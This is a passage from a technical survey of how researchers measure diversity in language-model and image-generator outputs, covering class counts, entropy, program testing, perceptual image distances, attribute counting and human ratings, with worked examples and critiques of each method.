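Distinct-k is the number of classes among k outputs (it is unrelated to the distinct-n of word counts). The procedure is greedy, meaning it never revises an earlier assignment.

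The classifier agreed with the human label on 79% of the test pairs, though an appendix gives 71%. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error on the higher figure is about 8 percentage points. The researchers also seem to have used these pairs to choose between classifiers and set the cut-off, which would slightly inflate the result.

If the classifier were wrong on a random 21% of comparisons, ten copies of one answer would form 2.1 classes on average, and ten completely different answers would form only 5.4. The average scores of real models ranged from 1.76 to 6.74, beyond both limits, so the classifier must make fewer errors on clear cases. Its errors could still make the differences between models look smaller than they are.

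### When the order changes the count

Sorting into classes works cleanly only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A also matches C. Judgments of usefulness need not be transitive. For example, a classifier of travel suggestions could reasonably match a week in Lisbon and Porto with a week in either city alone, but treat a week in Lisbon and a week in Porto as different.

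The count then depends on which suggestion comes last. If it is Porto, NoveltyBench compares it with a random member of the class that already holds the other two. It joins the class if the program picks the combined trip and starts a new one if the program picks Lisbon. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, remove this element of chance by comparing each output with all the earlier ones, but the order still matters:

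| Order of the outputs | Classes under the original rule | Classes under Xu and Zhang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, both cities, Porto | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Both cities, Lisbon, Porto | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Lisbon, Porto, both cities | 2 | 2 |

The classifier labels one-third of the pairs as different, whatever the order of the outputs. Researchers can report this share alongside the count, or shuffle the outputs several times and average the counts.

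### Adding quality to the count

NoveltyBench's second score, utility, describes a user who reads one output and then asks for another with probability p, called the patience. A duplicate is worth nothing to this user. The formula is

utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ,

where the sum runs over the k outputs, uᵢ is the quality of output i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the output starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as quality. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8 and took quality from a reward model, whose scores they converted to the ten-point scale.

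For example, take three outputs with qualities 8, 7 and 6, the second of which is a duplicate:

| Output | Quality | New class? | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | Yes | 1 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | No | 0.8 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | Yes | 0.64 | 3.84 |

The contributions add up to 11.84. Multiplying this sum by the fraction 0.2/0.488, or about 0.41, gives a utility of 4.85. If the second output had been new, the utility would be 7.15. Order also matters, since the same three outputs score 5.25 if the duplicate comes last.

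With ten outputs, the first carries 22% of the total weight. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24, and one that gave ten different perfect answers would score 10.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The original results cover 20 models, all of which had gone through alignment training. Each gave ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. These models are now old, but their scores show how the two measures can disagree:

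| Model | Classes in ten outputs | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of all 20 models, but its utility was below GPT-4o's because the answers were often poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility. Within the Gemma 2 family, the number of classes fell from 5.66 to 3.25 and then to 3.03 as the models grew larger.

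Old scores are still in use. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) lists utility scores for older models beside other creativity benchmarks but has none for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers have produced newer results, but with a changed set-up. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues drew 64 outputs per prompt in *Creative Priming* (2026), Xu and Zhang drew 15, and both studies used the 2025 classifier.

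| | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and Zhang | Albalak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outputs per prompt | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Classes for Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 4.3 | 18.1 |

In both Qwen3-8B results, the number of classes is about 28% of the number of outputs. This is probably a coincidence, because the share normally falls as the set grows, while a higher temperature tends to raise it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced only 2.8 classes in 64 outputs, about as many as GPT-4o produced in ten. The prompts differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the newer model's default answers were clearly still very repetitive.

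The same 64 outputs from Qwen3-8B had an average Vendi Score of 2.12, far below the 18.1 classes the classifier found. Answers that are rare or nearly alike add little to the Vendi Score, whereas every class adds one to a class count, even if it contains a single output and differs only slightly from another class. Neither figure can replace the other, and the two could give readers quite different impressions of the model.

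### Entropy from labelled stories

A judge can label features of stories instead of deciding whether whole stories match. Springer and colleagues asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, then gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes: summary, main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, type of invented world and imagery. The researchers calculated the entropy of each attribute's labels and called the average of the eight results semantic entropy. Because the name has its own label, this score would fall if every main character had the same name.

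They used it to test a training method meant to preserve diversity. During pretraining, the model learns to write short tags, such as a topic or a location, before each passage. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it how to respond given the tags but leaves its choice of tags almost untouched. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, the results were:

| Model | Average entropy | Effective number of labels |
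|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.56 | 377 |
| After ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6.88 | 118 |
| After training with tags | 8.30 | 315 |

The new method recovered about 85% of the entropy that ordinary fine-tuning had removed. Each effective number is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, assuming that the entropies are in bits, as elsewhere in the paper. A set of n stories has at most log₂ n bits of entropy (3.32 bits for ten stories), so scores this high require several hundred stories.

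Measuring each attribute separately and averaging the results ignores how the attributes combine. Suppose one set has two stories about Mara in a forest and two about Finn in a castle. In a second set, Mara and Finn each appear once in a forest and once in a castle. Name and location each have an entropy of 1 bit in both sets, but the first set has only two combinations of name and location, while the second has four.

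The labels can also add false variation. If the judge labelled half of several identical settings "forest" and the other half "woods", the entropy for location would be 1 bit instead of 0. However, one experiment suggests that the labels follow real differences. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 200,000 children's stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the entropy of the topics that the judge found in new stories rose with the number of topics in the training data.

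Semantic entropy does not measure quality, and base models often produce stories that are poor or off topic. Springer and colleagues therefore had the judge rate quality separately, from 1 to 5, and compared it with semantic entropy at several temperatures. At similar quality, the model trained with tags was more diverse than the ordinary one.

### Running programs to compare them

Researchers can test both the quality and the equivalence of programs by running them. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 108 programming contest problems into open-ended tasks. Each task described the input and gave an example but stated no goal, so a model could choose what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a value. Two valid programs were equivalent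 if they returned the same results on all the tests.

Grouping programs by their results on a set of tests ignores how the programs work. Two different methods of sorting a list fall into one class, which would be wrong for a student who wants to compare methods. Programs that differ only on unusual inputs can also fall into one class if the tests don't include those inputs. But the comparison includes the type of the result, so a program that returns the number 3 and one that returns the text "3" count as different.

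Shypula and colleagues measure effective semantic diversity, the variation in meaning among outputs that reach a required level of quality. The simplest form of the measure divides the number of different valid programs by the total number of programs. They also used 100 creative writing prompts, for which GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two stories is the product of their quality scores multiplied by 1 minus their similarity, so two unrelated stories of quality 0.5 have a distance of 0.25.

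The main comparisons used a smaller and a larger size of both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including base models and versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. On the programming tasks, models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning had effective diversity 0.77 standard deviations higher than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Among valid programs alone, however, the output of the DPO and reinforcement learning models was more repetitive. Their overall score was still higher because they produced so many more valid programs.

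For creative writing, the paper's summary reports the same advantage over supervised fine-tuning, but the individual scores in its appendix do not show one for DPO. Across 12 matched results, effective diversity averaged 16.9 out of 100 both after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, compared with 9.1 for the base models. The results for Llama 3.1 8B with a plain prompt show why the scores can end up so close:

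| Version | Quality | Diversity ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, further training made the stories better but also more alike, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. A developer who saw only the last column could easily miss both changes. The evidence that preference tuning increases effective diversity is therefore stronger when preference-tuned models are compared with base models than with supervised fine-tuned models.

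### A flaw in the pairwise formula

The simple count, divided by the number of programs, tends to fall as a set grows. The number of valid programs varies by model, so to compare valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues averaged the distance over all pairs. A pair has a distance of 0 if both programs fail, or if both are valid and equivalent. Every other pair has a distance of 1, including one with a valid program and a failure.

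As a result, failures can raise the score. If a model writes the same valid program five times and fails five times, 5 × 5 = 25 of the 45 pairs are mixed, and the score is 0.56. If it writes that program ten times without failing, the score is 0. Giving mixed pairs a distance of 0 removes the problem:

| Ten programs | Pairwise score | Different valid programs ÷ 10 | Pairwise score, mixed pairs at 0 |
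|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical valid | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Five identical valid, five failures | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Five different valid, five failures | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Ten different valid | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The flaw could affect comparisons between stages of training. If a model's success rate rose from 10% to 50% but every working program was the same, its pairwise score would rise from 0.20 to 0.56. The main text adopts the pairwise formula, but an appendix describes the simple count as sufficient for most of the experiments, so it is unclear how much the flaw contributed to the advantage of preference-tuned models on the programming tasks. The flaw cannot explain the greater repetition among their valid programs, because that comparison contains no failures. The formula for stories avoids the problem because a story with a quality of 0 has a distance of 0 from every other story.

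### Quality thresholds and unusual work

Albalak and colleagues discard outputs that fall below a threshold for quality or for distance from the original model's usual answers, then count the classes that remain. Two of the training methods they compared on Qwen3-8B show how much these thresholds matter. DGRPO rewards answers whose embeddings are far from those of the model's other answers, while DARLING rewards answers that fall into small equivalence classes. Both methods also rewarded quality, and the versions compared here rewarded distance from the original model's usual answers as well.

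| Method | All classes in 64 outputs | Classes after filtering | Score over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGRPO | 33.4 | 7.6 | 658 |
| DARLING | 28.1 | 16.4 | 639 |

DGRPO produced more classes before filtering, but DARLING had more than twice as many left afterwards. The last column combines the counts at every pair of thresholds for quality and distance, and the methods were almost equal on this combined measure. Anyone who reports a single threshold should therefore explain why it suits the task.

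A filter can also remove good work if the judge prefers familiar answers. Suppose a reader would score three different stories 8 each, but a judge gives the conventional story 8 and the two unusual ones 4. A threshold of 5 reduces the count from three classes to one. NoveltyBench's utility would fall less sharply, from 8 to 5.64, because it gives low-scoring outputs less weight instead of discarding them.

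There is reason to expect this kind of error, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that human raters prefer typical text. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn the same preference, and NoveltyBench takes its quality scores from a reward model. Developers use similar models in alignment training, so the benchmark may overrate the style that this training encourages.

Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges and reward models measure quality imperfectly. Their judge rates surprise alongside coherence, clarity and other criteria, which should give unusual answers some credit. Testing programs by running them avoids questions of taste, because a strange program is valid if it works. However, a program that returns 0 for every input is also valid. Human judgment is also biased, because raters tend to mark low-quality sets as less diverse.

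To limit the problems that filtering causes, researchers can report the number of classes before filtering and at several thresholds. A fall in the unfiltered count may reflect fewer errors as well as fewer alternatives. People can also read a sample of the rejected outputs to check whether the filter removed nonsense or stories that the judge simply found strange.

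## Measuring variation in images, from pixels to named attributes

Ten pictures of an apple can differ in the colour of the apple, the table under it or grain too fine to notice. Researchers can average the distance between pairs of pictures, as they do with texts, but they must first choose how to measure that distance. Some measures compare the pictures pixel by pixel. Other methods use a program to label the colour of each apple and then count the labels.

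### Pixel distance and structural similarity

Mean squared error, a simple pixel distance, averages the squared differences between pixels in the same position in two images. If black is 0 and white is 1, a row of stripes, 0, 1, 0, 1, becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 when it moves by one pixel. Every pixel has changed by 1, so the error is 1, the largest possible. Yet *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) gives a one-pixel shift as an example of a change that people cannot see.

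The error can also be small when the change is the only one a user cares about. Suppose a user asks for apples of different colours, and an apple that fills a tenth of the picture turns from pure red to pure green. Two of the three numbers for each apple pixel (red, green and blue) change by 1, so the average error is 2/3 over the apple and 0.067 over the whole picture, one-fifteenth of the error for the stripes.

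The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures instead of single pixels. For each window, it multiplies a term for average brightness, a term for contrast and a term for how closely the patterns of light and dark correlate. Identical windows score 1. Making a whole picture slightly brighter barely lowers the score, because the pattern stays the same. SSIM still fails on the shifted stripes. Their brightness and contrast match, but their correlation is −1, so the score is about −1, the lowest possible. Researchers often calculate SSIM on grey versions of the pictures, in which case changing an apple from red to an equally bright green would leave the score at 1.

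Both measures work well for comparing a photograph with a compressed copy of it, because the two line up. Separately generated images almost never line up, so averaging either measure over a set of them would mostly reflect differences in where objects appear in the frame.

### Distances learned from human judgments

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures the distance between two images in a way fitted to people's judgments of similarity. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 judgments, most of them about which of two altered 64-by-64-pixel patches was closer to an original. The alterations included noise, blur, colour changes, small movements and the typical errors of neural networks. *CLPIPS* (2026) describes the calculation, in which a program runs both images through a network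 trained to recognise objects and takes the network's internal values at several layers. The program then normalises these values and calculates a weighted distance between them, using weights fitted to the human judgments.

Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to limit how much an image's meaning influenced people's judgments of similarity. A patch may show leaves without showing whether they belong to a tree or a salad. LPIPS is therefore well suited to detecting noise and blur, but its training included few judgments about what a whole picture shows.

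Fu and colleagues trained DreamSim on human comparisons of whole images. They generated 100,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two others made from the same prompt, and asked people which of the two was more like the reference. They kept only the 20,019 triplets on which at least six people had voted and all had agreed. They then joined the embeddings of three encoders and adjusted the encoders to make the distances between images match people's choices. DreamSim matched the human choice on 96.2% of held-out triplets, compared with 90.8% for the joined embeddings before the adjustment.

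The researchers also altered the images to find out what DreamSim's choices depended on. Flipping the reference image changed those choices least. Removing colour, shading or structure had larger effects, and replacing the main object with noise changed the choices more than replacing the background did.

Fu and colleagues discarded about four-fifths of their triplets, so the 96.2% figure applies only to comparisons with an obvious answer. People often disagree because they attend to different features. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether colour or shape matters.

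Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, removed this ambiguity by naming the feature to compare. They showed people three generated images and asked them to pick the odd one out in that feature, such as lighting or pose.

| Choice compared with a random person's | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% |
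| Another random person | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim pick the same image whichever feature is being compared, so they could not be right about both lighting and pose when the two pointed to different images. Wang and colleagues then trained a measure called TPIPS, which takes the name of the feature as text, and it came within 2.8 points of the human figure. A program could score above that figure. If people split four to one, two random votes agree 68% of the time, but a program that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random vote 80% of the time. TPIPS cannot fully separate a feature from the object shown. When it compared images with a picture of two ducks by number of objects, it scored other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things.

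### From pairs to sets

To score a set, researchers can average LPIPS or DreamSim distances over all its pairs. A measure that agrees with people on triplets can still rank sets differently from them, because a triplet only tests which of two distances is smaller, whereas an average depends on how large the distances are. Two invented sets of three pictures show the problem:

| Set | Distances between pairs | Average | Average of squared distances |
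|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies and one very different picture | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Three moderately different pictures | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Squaring doesn't change which of two distances is smaller, so the original and squared versions would give the same result on every triplet. But the second set is more diverse according to the original version, and the first is more diverse according to the squared one. People would have to compare whole sets to show which ranking matches perception.

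### What general image encoders keep

Many studies embed images with encoders that other researchers trained for other purposes, then compare the embeddings using an average distance, the Vendi Score or Fréchet distance. The information an encoder keeps about an image depends on how the encoder was trained.

The Inception network learned to sort photographs into categories. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) suggests that its embeddings are good at revealing near-identical pictures but unreliable when pictures show the same animal against different backgrounds. Pictures of one breed of dog on a beach, in snow and in a kitchen could therefore score as varied even if the user wanted different breeds.

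CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and the caption "an apple on a table" fits a red apple as well as a green one. Fu and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, relied less on colour than DreamSim did. When they searched for similar pictures, OpenCLIP's results tended to share the type of object, while those from LPIPS tended to share a background colour. Measuring diversity with CLIP's embeddings could therefore understate the variation in a set of apples in five colours.

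DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions or category labels, and its embeddings can spread widely because of features that nobody asked to vary. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) found this when they tested *T-DIG*, a system in which users type what should change from one picture to the next. They compared it with CADS, which adds noise to the generator's encoding of the prompt and doesn't let users choose what varies. CADS came within 0.05 of T-DIG on a diversity score based on DINOv2. On a TPIPS score for the requested feature, CADS gained 0.08 to 0.17 over ordinary sampling, and T-DIG gained 0.14 to 0.26. The TPIPS comparison favours T-DIG because Khanuja and colleagues had trained it to raise that score. Human raters provided independent support, judging T-DIG's sets more varied in the requested feature in 64% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the generator and the rival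 method.

Pictures can also look different while expressing the same idea. Five pictures of "time" might all show an hourglass, as an oil painting, a photograph, a cartoon, a sculpture and a neon sign. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) calls this pseudo-diversity. To detect it, a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, describes the visual metaphor in each image. A program then compares the distances between these descriptions with the distances between the images. The benchmark counts a distance as high when it exceeds the median of all the groups tested, so about half of the groups would count as having varied metaphors even if every generator relied on hourglasses.

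### Counting attributes

Instead of looking for a distance that responds to the right feature, researchers can name the feature and count its values. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, automated this for common objects. For a cookie, the method works as follows:

1. A language model writes six prompts that mention a cookie without describing it. Three are ordinary, such as a cookie at Christmas, and three are unusual, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. The image generator makes 100 pictures for each.
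2. The language model lists about four attributes that could vary, such as shape, with a question and a set of possible values for each.
3. A vision-language model answers the question for every picture, and a language model matches the answer to a listed value. The method drops pictures that fit none of them.
4. For each attribute, the score is the entropy of the values divided by the logarithm of the number of values on the list. It runs from 0, when all the cookies share one value, to 1, when they are spread evenly over the whole list.

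*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to pictures of ten everyday things, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. It uses separate questions for the object and the background, so varying the road behind the same car raises only the background score. It also replaces the entropy with an effective number, which it rescales as (effective number − 1) / (number of listed values − 1).

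Both scores depend on the length of the list, as 100 invented cookies show:

| Shapes of the cookies | GRADE, 4 listed | GeoDiv, 4 listed | GRADE, 16 listed | GeoDiv, 16 listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 round, 2 square | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 50 round, 50 square | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 25 of each of four shapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the language model lists more possible shapes, the same cookie images get a lower diversity score. A single study scores every generator against the same list, so comparisons between generators are more reliable than the scores themselves.

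GRADE's main score also pools the pictures from all six prompts, which mixes diversity within each prompt with diversity across prompts. The generator FLUX.1-dev averaged 0.47 on pooled pictures but only 0.32 within single prompts. The lower figure is more relevant to a user who sends one request several times.

The main advantage of counting attributes is that developers can see what went wrong, which they could not tell from an average distance between embeddings. In GeoDiv, for example, 99% of the Egyptian houses from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were stone, and 88% of the British ones were brick.

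Rassin and colleagues also checked whether established measures already captured this information. For 50 pairs of an object and an attribute, they measured how much generated pictures differed from real ones in that attribute, and compared the result with Fréchet distance and recall, based on CLIP or Inception. Across three generators, the correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.18. For picnic baskets, recall based on CLIP was very low although nearly all the real and generated baskets were wicker. The baskets may well have differed in other ways, so the low correlations show that the measures capture different things, but not which is better. Each collection also held only 115 pictures, which is few for a reliable Fréchet distance.

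### Wrong labels and missing values

Counting is only as good as the labels. Both studies compared models' answers with the majority answer of three crowdworkers:

| Study | Labelling model | Test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rassin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 pictures, many questions | 90.2% |
| Rassin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,800 pictures, shape of a cake | 92.8% |
| Basu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 240 picture–question pairs | 86% |
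| Basu and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same 240 | 83% |
| Basu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | The same 240 | 81% |
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6 | The same 240 | 68% |

With 240 pairs, the margin of error is 4 to 6 points, so the order of the first three models in GeoDiv could be due to chance, but LLaVA is clearly worse.

Agreement also varied by image generator. For cakes, it was 88% on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 99.5% on those from SDXL-Turbo. Errors make a generator's pictures seem more varied than they are. Suppose both generators made only round cakes, with no variation in shape, the list had four shapes, and every error named the same wrong shape. Stable Diffusion 1.4 would score 0.26 and SDXL-Turbo 0.02.

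Synonyms have the same effect, as with the story settings labelled "forest" and "woods". Rassin and colleagues checked their lists for duplicates, but a published example still includes both "circular" and "round" among nine shapes for a bin.

Rassin and colleagues examined 1,000 answers and found 115 that matched nothing on the list. The generator had left out the object in 92 of these cases, the model or the crowdworkers had answered wrongly in 20, and the list lacked the right value in only 3.

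A missing attribute is harder to detect, because pictures are labeled only for the attributes on the list. When Khanuja and colleagues showed people pictures of a group at a table with laptops and books, one person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another different activities, and a third different ethnicities. For a comic-book panel, someone asked for surprising endings, which an automatic list would probably omit. Researchers can reduce the risk of missing attributes by showing users default pictures and asking what they would change before finalizing the list.

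### Categories inferred from appearance

Questions about people need more care. GRADE labels people as male or female, and it counted 99.6% of the detectives generated by SDXL as male. A generated detective has no identity beyond the picture, so the label records only how the figure looks to the labelling model. GRADE also drops pictures that fit neither label, which removes some of the variation it is meant to measure.

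High agreement with crowdworkers does not solve this, because the model and the workers may rely on the same stereotypes about hair or clothing. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) compared human and model-based evaluation of Stable Diffusion for fairness and found that models could replace people in three of four components. They also warn that a model's biases can carry over into the result, and that human evaluation needs a large, representative sample. Their example list of race categories has six entries, with "Asian" and "Indian" listed separately. Merging those two could lower the measured diversity of the same pictures.

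Basu and colleagues compared the model's ratings of wealth and upkeep in GeoDiv with those of people from the countries shown, and found correlations of 0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for upkeep. A related problem is that they could not find raters for Nigeria, which is one of the countries most often depicted as poor according to their scores.

Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that people could compare the demographic diversity of two sets of images directly, without a classifier. The raters would still judge by appearance, so the result should be reported as a description of how the pictures look. This may be acceptable for a recruitment leaflet, since its readers will also judge by appearance.

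### Which changes each measure detects

The table shows each measure's expected response when two pictures differ in one way, based on the test results above and the measure's design. The exact response depends on the pictures.

| Change | Pixel distance | SSIM | LPIPS | DreamSim | Inception, CLIP, DINOv2 | Attribute counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of one pixel | Large for fine patterns | Large for fine patterns | Small | Small | Small | None |
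| Visible noise | Grows with the noise | Large | Large | Moderate | Varies | None, unless it causes wrong labels |
| New background, same object | Large | Large | Large | Moderate | Often large | Only if a question covers the background |
| New pose | Large if the object is large | Large if the object is large | Moderate | Moderate | Varies | Only if pose is listed |
| New colour on a small object | Small | Small, or none in grey | Small to moderate | Moderate | Often small | Full, if colour is listed |
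| New type of object | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Moderate | Large | Usually large | Full, if type is listed |

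## Asking people how varied a set of texts is

Measures based on words, embeddings and labels can rank the same sets of texts in different orders. Researchers have to ask readers to find out which order matches what readers notice. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) developed a method for this that later studies have reused. Few researchers had collected ratings of diversity before, so Tevet and Berant first tested whether people could judge it reliably. They then compared people's ratings with automatic scores on sets of texts whose diversity they had controlled.

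The texts were short. One task was to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story, another was to reply to a Reddit comment, and the third was to complete a three-word opening from film dialogue. Each set contained several responses to the same story, comment or opening. The raters were crowdworkers who were native English speakers.

### Four ways to ask

Tevet and Berant tried four formats:

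| Format | What the rater does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | Rates the diversity of the set from 1 to 5 | Recommended |
| Pairs of texts | Rates the similarity of every two texts from 1 to 5, and a program averages the ratings | Less accurate and three times as expensive |
| Named aspect | Rates only the form diversity or only the content diversity of the set | Little gain from asking about content |
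| Two sets | Says which of two sets is more diverse | No clear advantage |

Raters can also judge texts in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five texts to 45 for ten. The researchers used only five texts for this format, and an experiment still cost $1,120, compared with $360 for whole sets. On the Reddit replies, pair ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the temperature that produced the texts, while whole-set ratings reached 0.81. The comparison slightly favours whole sets, because those raters saw ten texts. Averaging over pairs can also hide duplicates, as mean pairwise distance does.

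### Preparing the raters

A pilot with graduate students revealed two difficulties. The students gave low diversity ratings to sets of poor texts, even when the texts differed a lot, and they struggled to judge sets of more than ten responses. The researchers also wanted to be sure that raters read the story or comment before judging the responses to it. They therefore put the questions in this order:

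1. The worker reads the context and writes a response to it.
2. The worker rates the quality of the first response in the set.
3. The worker rates the diversity of the whole set, with an instruction to ignore quality.

The quality question lets workers express their opinion of the writing before they reach the diversity question.

The limit of ten applied to single sentences, so it is probably lower for stories. Because of this limit, people cannot directly judge the sets of 64 or more outputs that some automatic measures use, so researchers can only show them smaller samples.

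Tevet and Berant decided how many ratings to buy by increasing the number of sets in one series of experiments and the number of ratings per set in another. They settled on 200 sets with 10 ratings each, the smallest numbers at which the results were stable. At $0.18 per rating, the 2,000 ratings cost $360. Extra ratings make the average for each set more precise. If individual ratings of a set have a standard deviation of 1 point (an invented value), the average of ten has a standard error of 0.32. Extra sets are still necessary because ratings of one set don't measure the diversity of another. These sample sizes suit sets that differ as clearly as these did, but comparing two similar models would probably require more.

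### Two tests with known answers

Checking a rating requires sets whose diversity is known in advance. In the first test, language models much weaker than today's, including GPT-2, wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. The test assumed that a good measure would rise with the temperature. For a story about a fire next door, most of the endings at temperature 0.25 were "It was a fire", and some of those at 1.1 made no sense.

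People wrote the sets for the second test. Each writer gave five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then chose one and reworded it five times without changing its meaning. For each task, this produced 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low. Because the wording varied in both kinds of set, a measure of form should distinguish them poorly.

The score for this test is the share of sets that the best single threshold sorts correctly. Suppose three high-diversity sets have average ratings of 4.5, 4.0 and 3.1, and three low-diversity sets have 3.4, 2.0 and 1.8. A threshold of 3.0 sorts five of the six correctly, and no other threshold does better, so the accuracy is 83%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

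| Test | Measure | Story endings | Reddit replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (rank correlation) | Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| | Sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Content (accuracy) | Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| | Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| | Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

### Why the order reverses

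Distinct-n, the share of word sequences that are distinct, did best in the first test and worst in the second. Temperature affects how each token is chosen, so distinct-n follows it closely whether or not the meaning changes. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly affects form. A researcher who ran only the first test could have decided that distinct-n was a better judge of diversity than people. The result therefore depends on which kind of variation the researcher controls.

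Temperature does have some effect on content. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that the sets in the temperature test can include duplicates, so low-diversity sets may repeat meaning as well as wording. Text quality may also explain the lower human correlations. The texts became worse as the temperature rose, and raters who could not fully ignore quality would have given lower diversity scores to the sets from the highest temperatures.

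The rating scale may have contributed too. When raters compared two sets directly, their choices had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.89 with the difference in temperature, about as high as those of the automatic measures.

### How large the human advantage is

In the content test, people were more accurate than the sentence embeddings by 5 points on story endings, 2 on Reddit replies and 8 on completions. With 200 sets per task, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 3 to 5 points, so the gap on replies could be due to chance.

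People outperformed automatic measures more consistently on a harder version of the test. Tevet and Berant collected a larger dataset, McDiv, with about 6,000 sets, and selected half of it so that distinct-n would not help tell high-diversity sets from low-diversity ones. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, divided them into groups of 40, and took equal numbers of high-diversity and low-diversity sets from each group. On samples from this subset, human ratings sorted 90% of story endings, 85% of replies and 94% of completions correctly. The best automatic measure for each task sorted 85%, 79% and 90% correctly, respectively.

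People had more trouble separating form from content. Their ratings of content diversity alone were about as accurate as their ratings of the whole set, at 94%, 83% and 88%. Ratings of form diversity should have been about 50% accurate, because the writers varied their wording in both kinds of set, but they were 65%, 79% and 68% accurate. Part of the excess over 50% may reflect real differences in wording, which distinct-n also detected. But on the replies, form ratings separated the sets much better than distinct-n did, which suggests that differences in meaning influenced people's ratings of wording. Researchers therefore cannot rely on getting a rating of one aspect just by asking for it.

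Khoriaty and colleagues noticed that writers often chose unusually specific or dramatic responses to reword. The low-diversity sets therefore differ from the others in how surprising their content is, which could distort the scores from a measure that responds to surprise. Choosing these responses at random would have avoided this.

The encoders in these comparisons also date from 2020 or earlier, so the human advantage may be smaller with current ones. But using a newer model does not guarantee a higher score. Khoriaty and colleagues ran the content test with Decan, their measure of how well a base model predicts each output from the others. Decan scored 3 to 17 points below the old sentence embeddings across nine versions of the test, and a larger base model did not close the gap. This is a result for only one measure, so it remains unclear how well modern encoders would do.

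### Later comparisons with people

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding measures with human judgments of much longer texts, research proposals that groups of language-model agents had written after discussing a topic. Five doctoral students in AI each looked at 100 pairs of proposal sets, without knowing which system had produced them, and chose the set with the more diverse research ideas. The set that the majority chose also had the higher Vendi Score in 87% of comparisons, the greater mean pairwise distance in 81%, and the greater distance from the average embedding in 82%.

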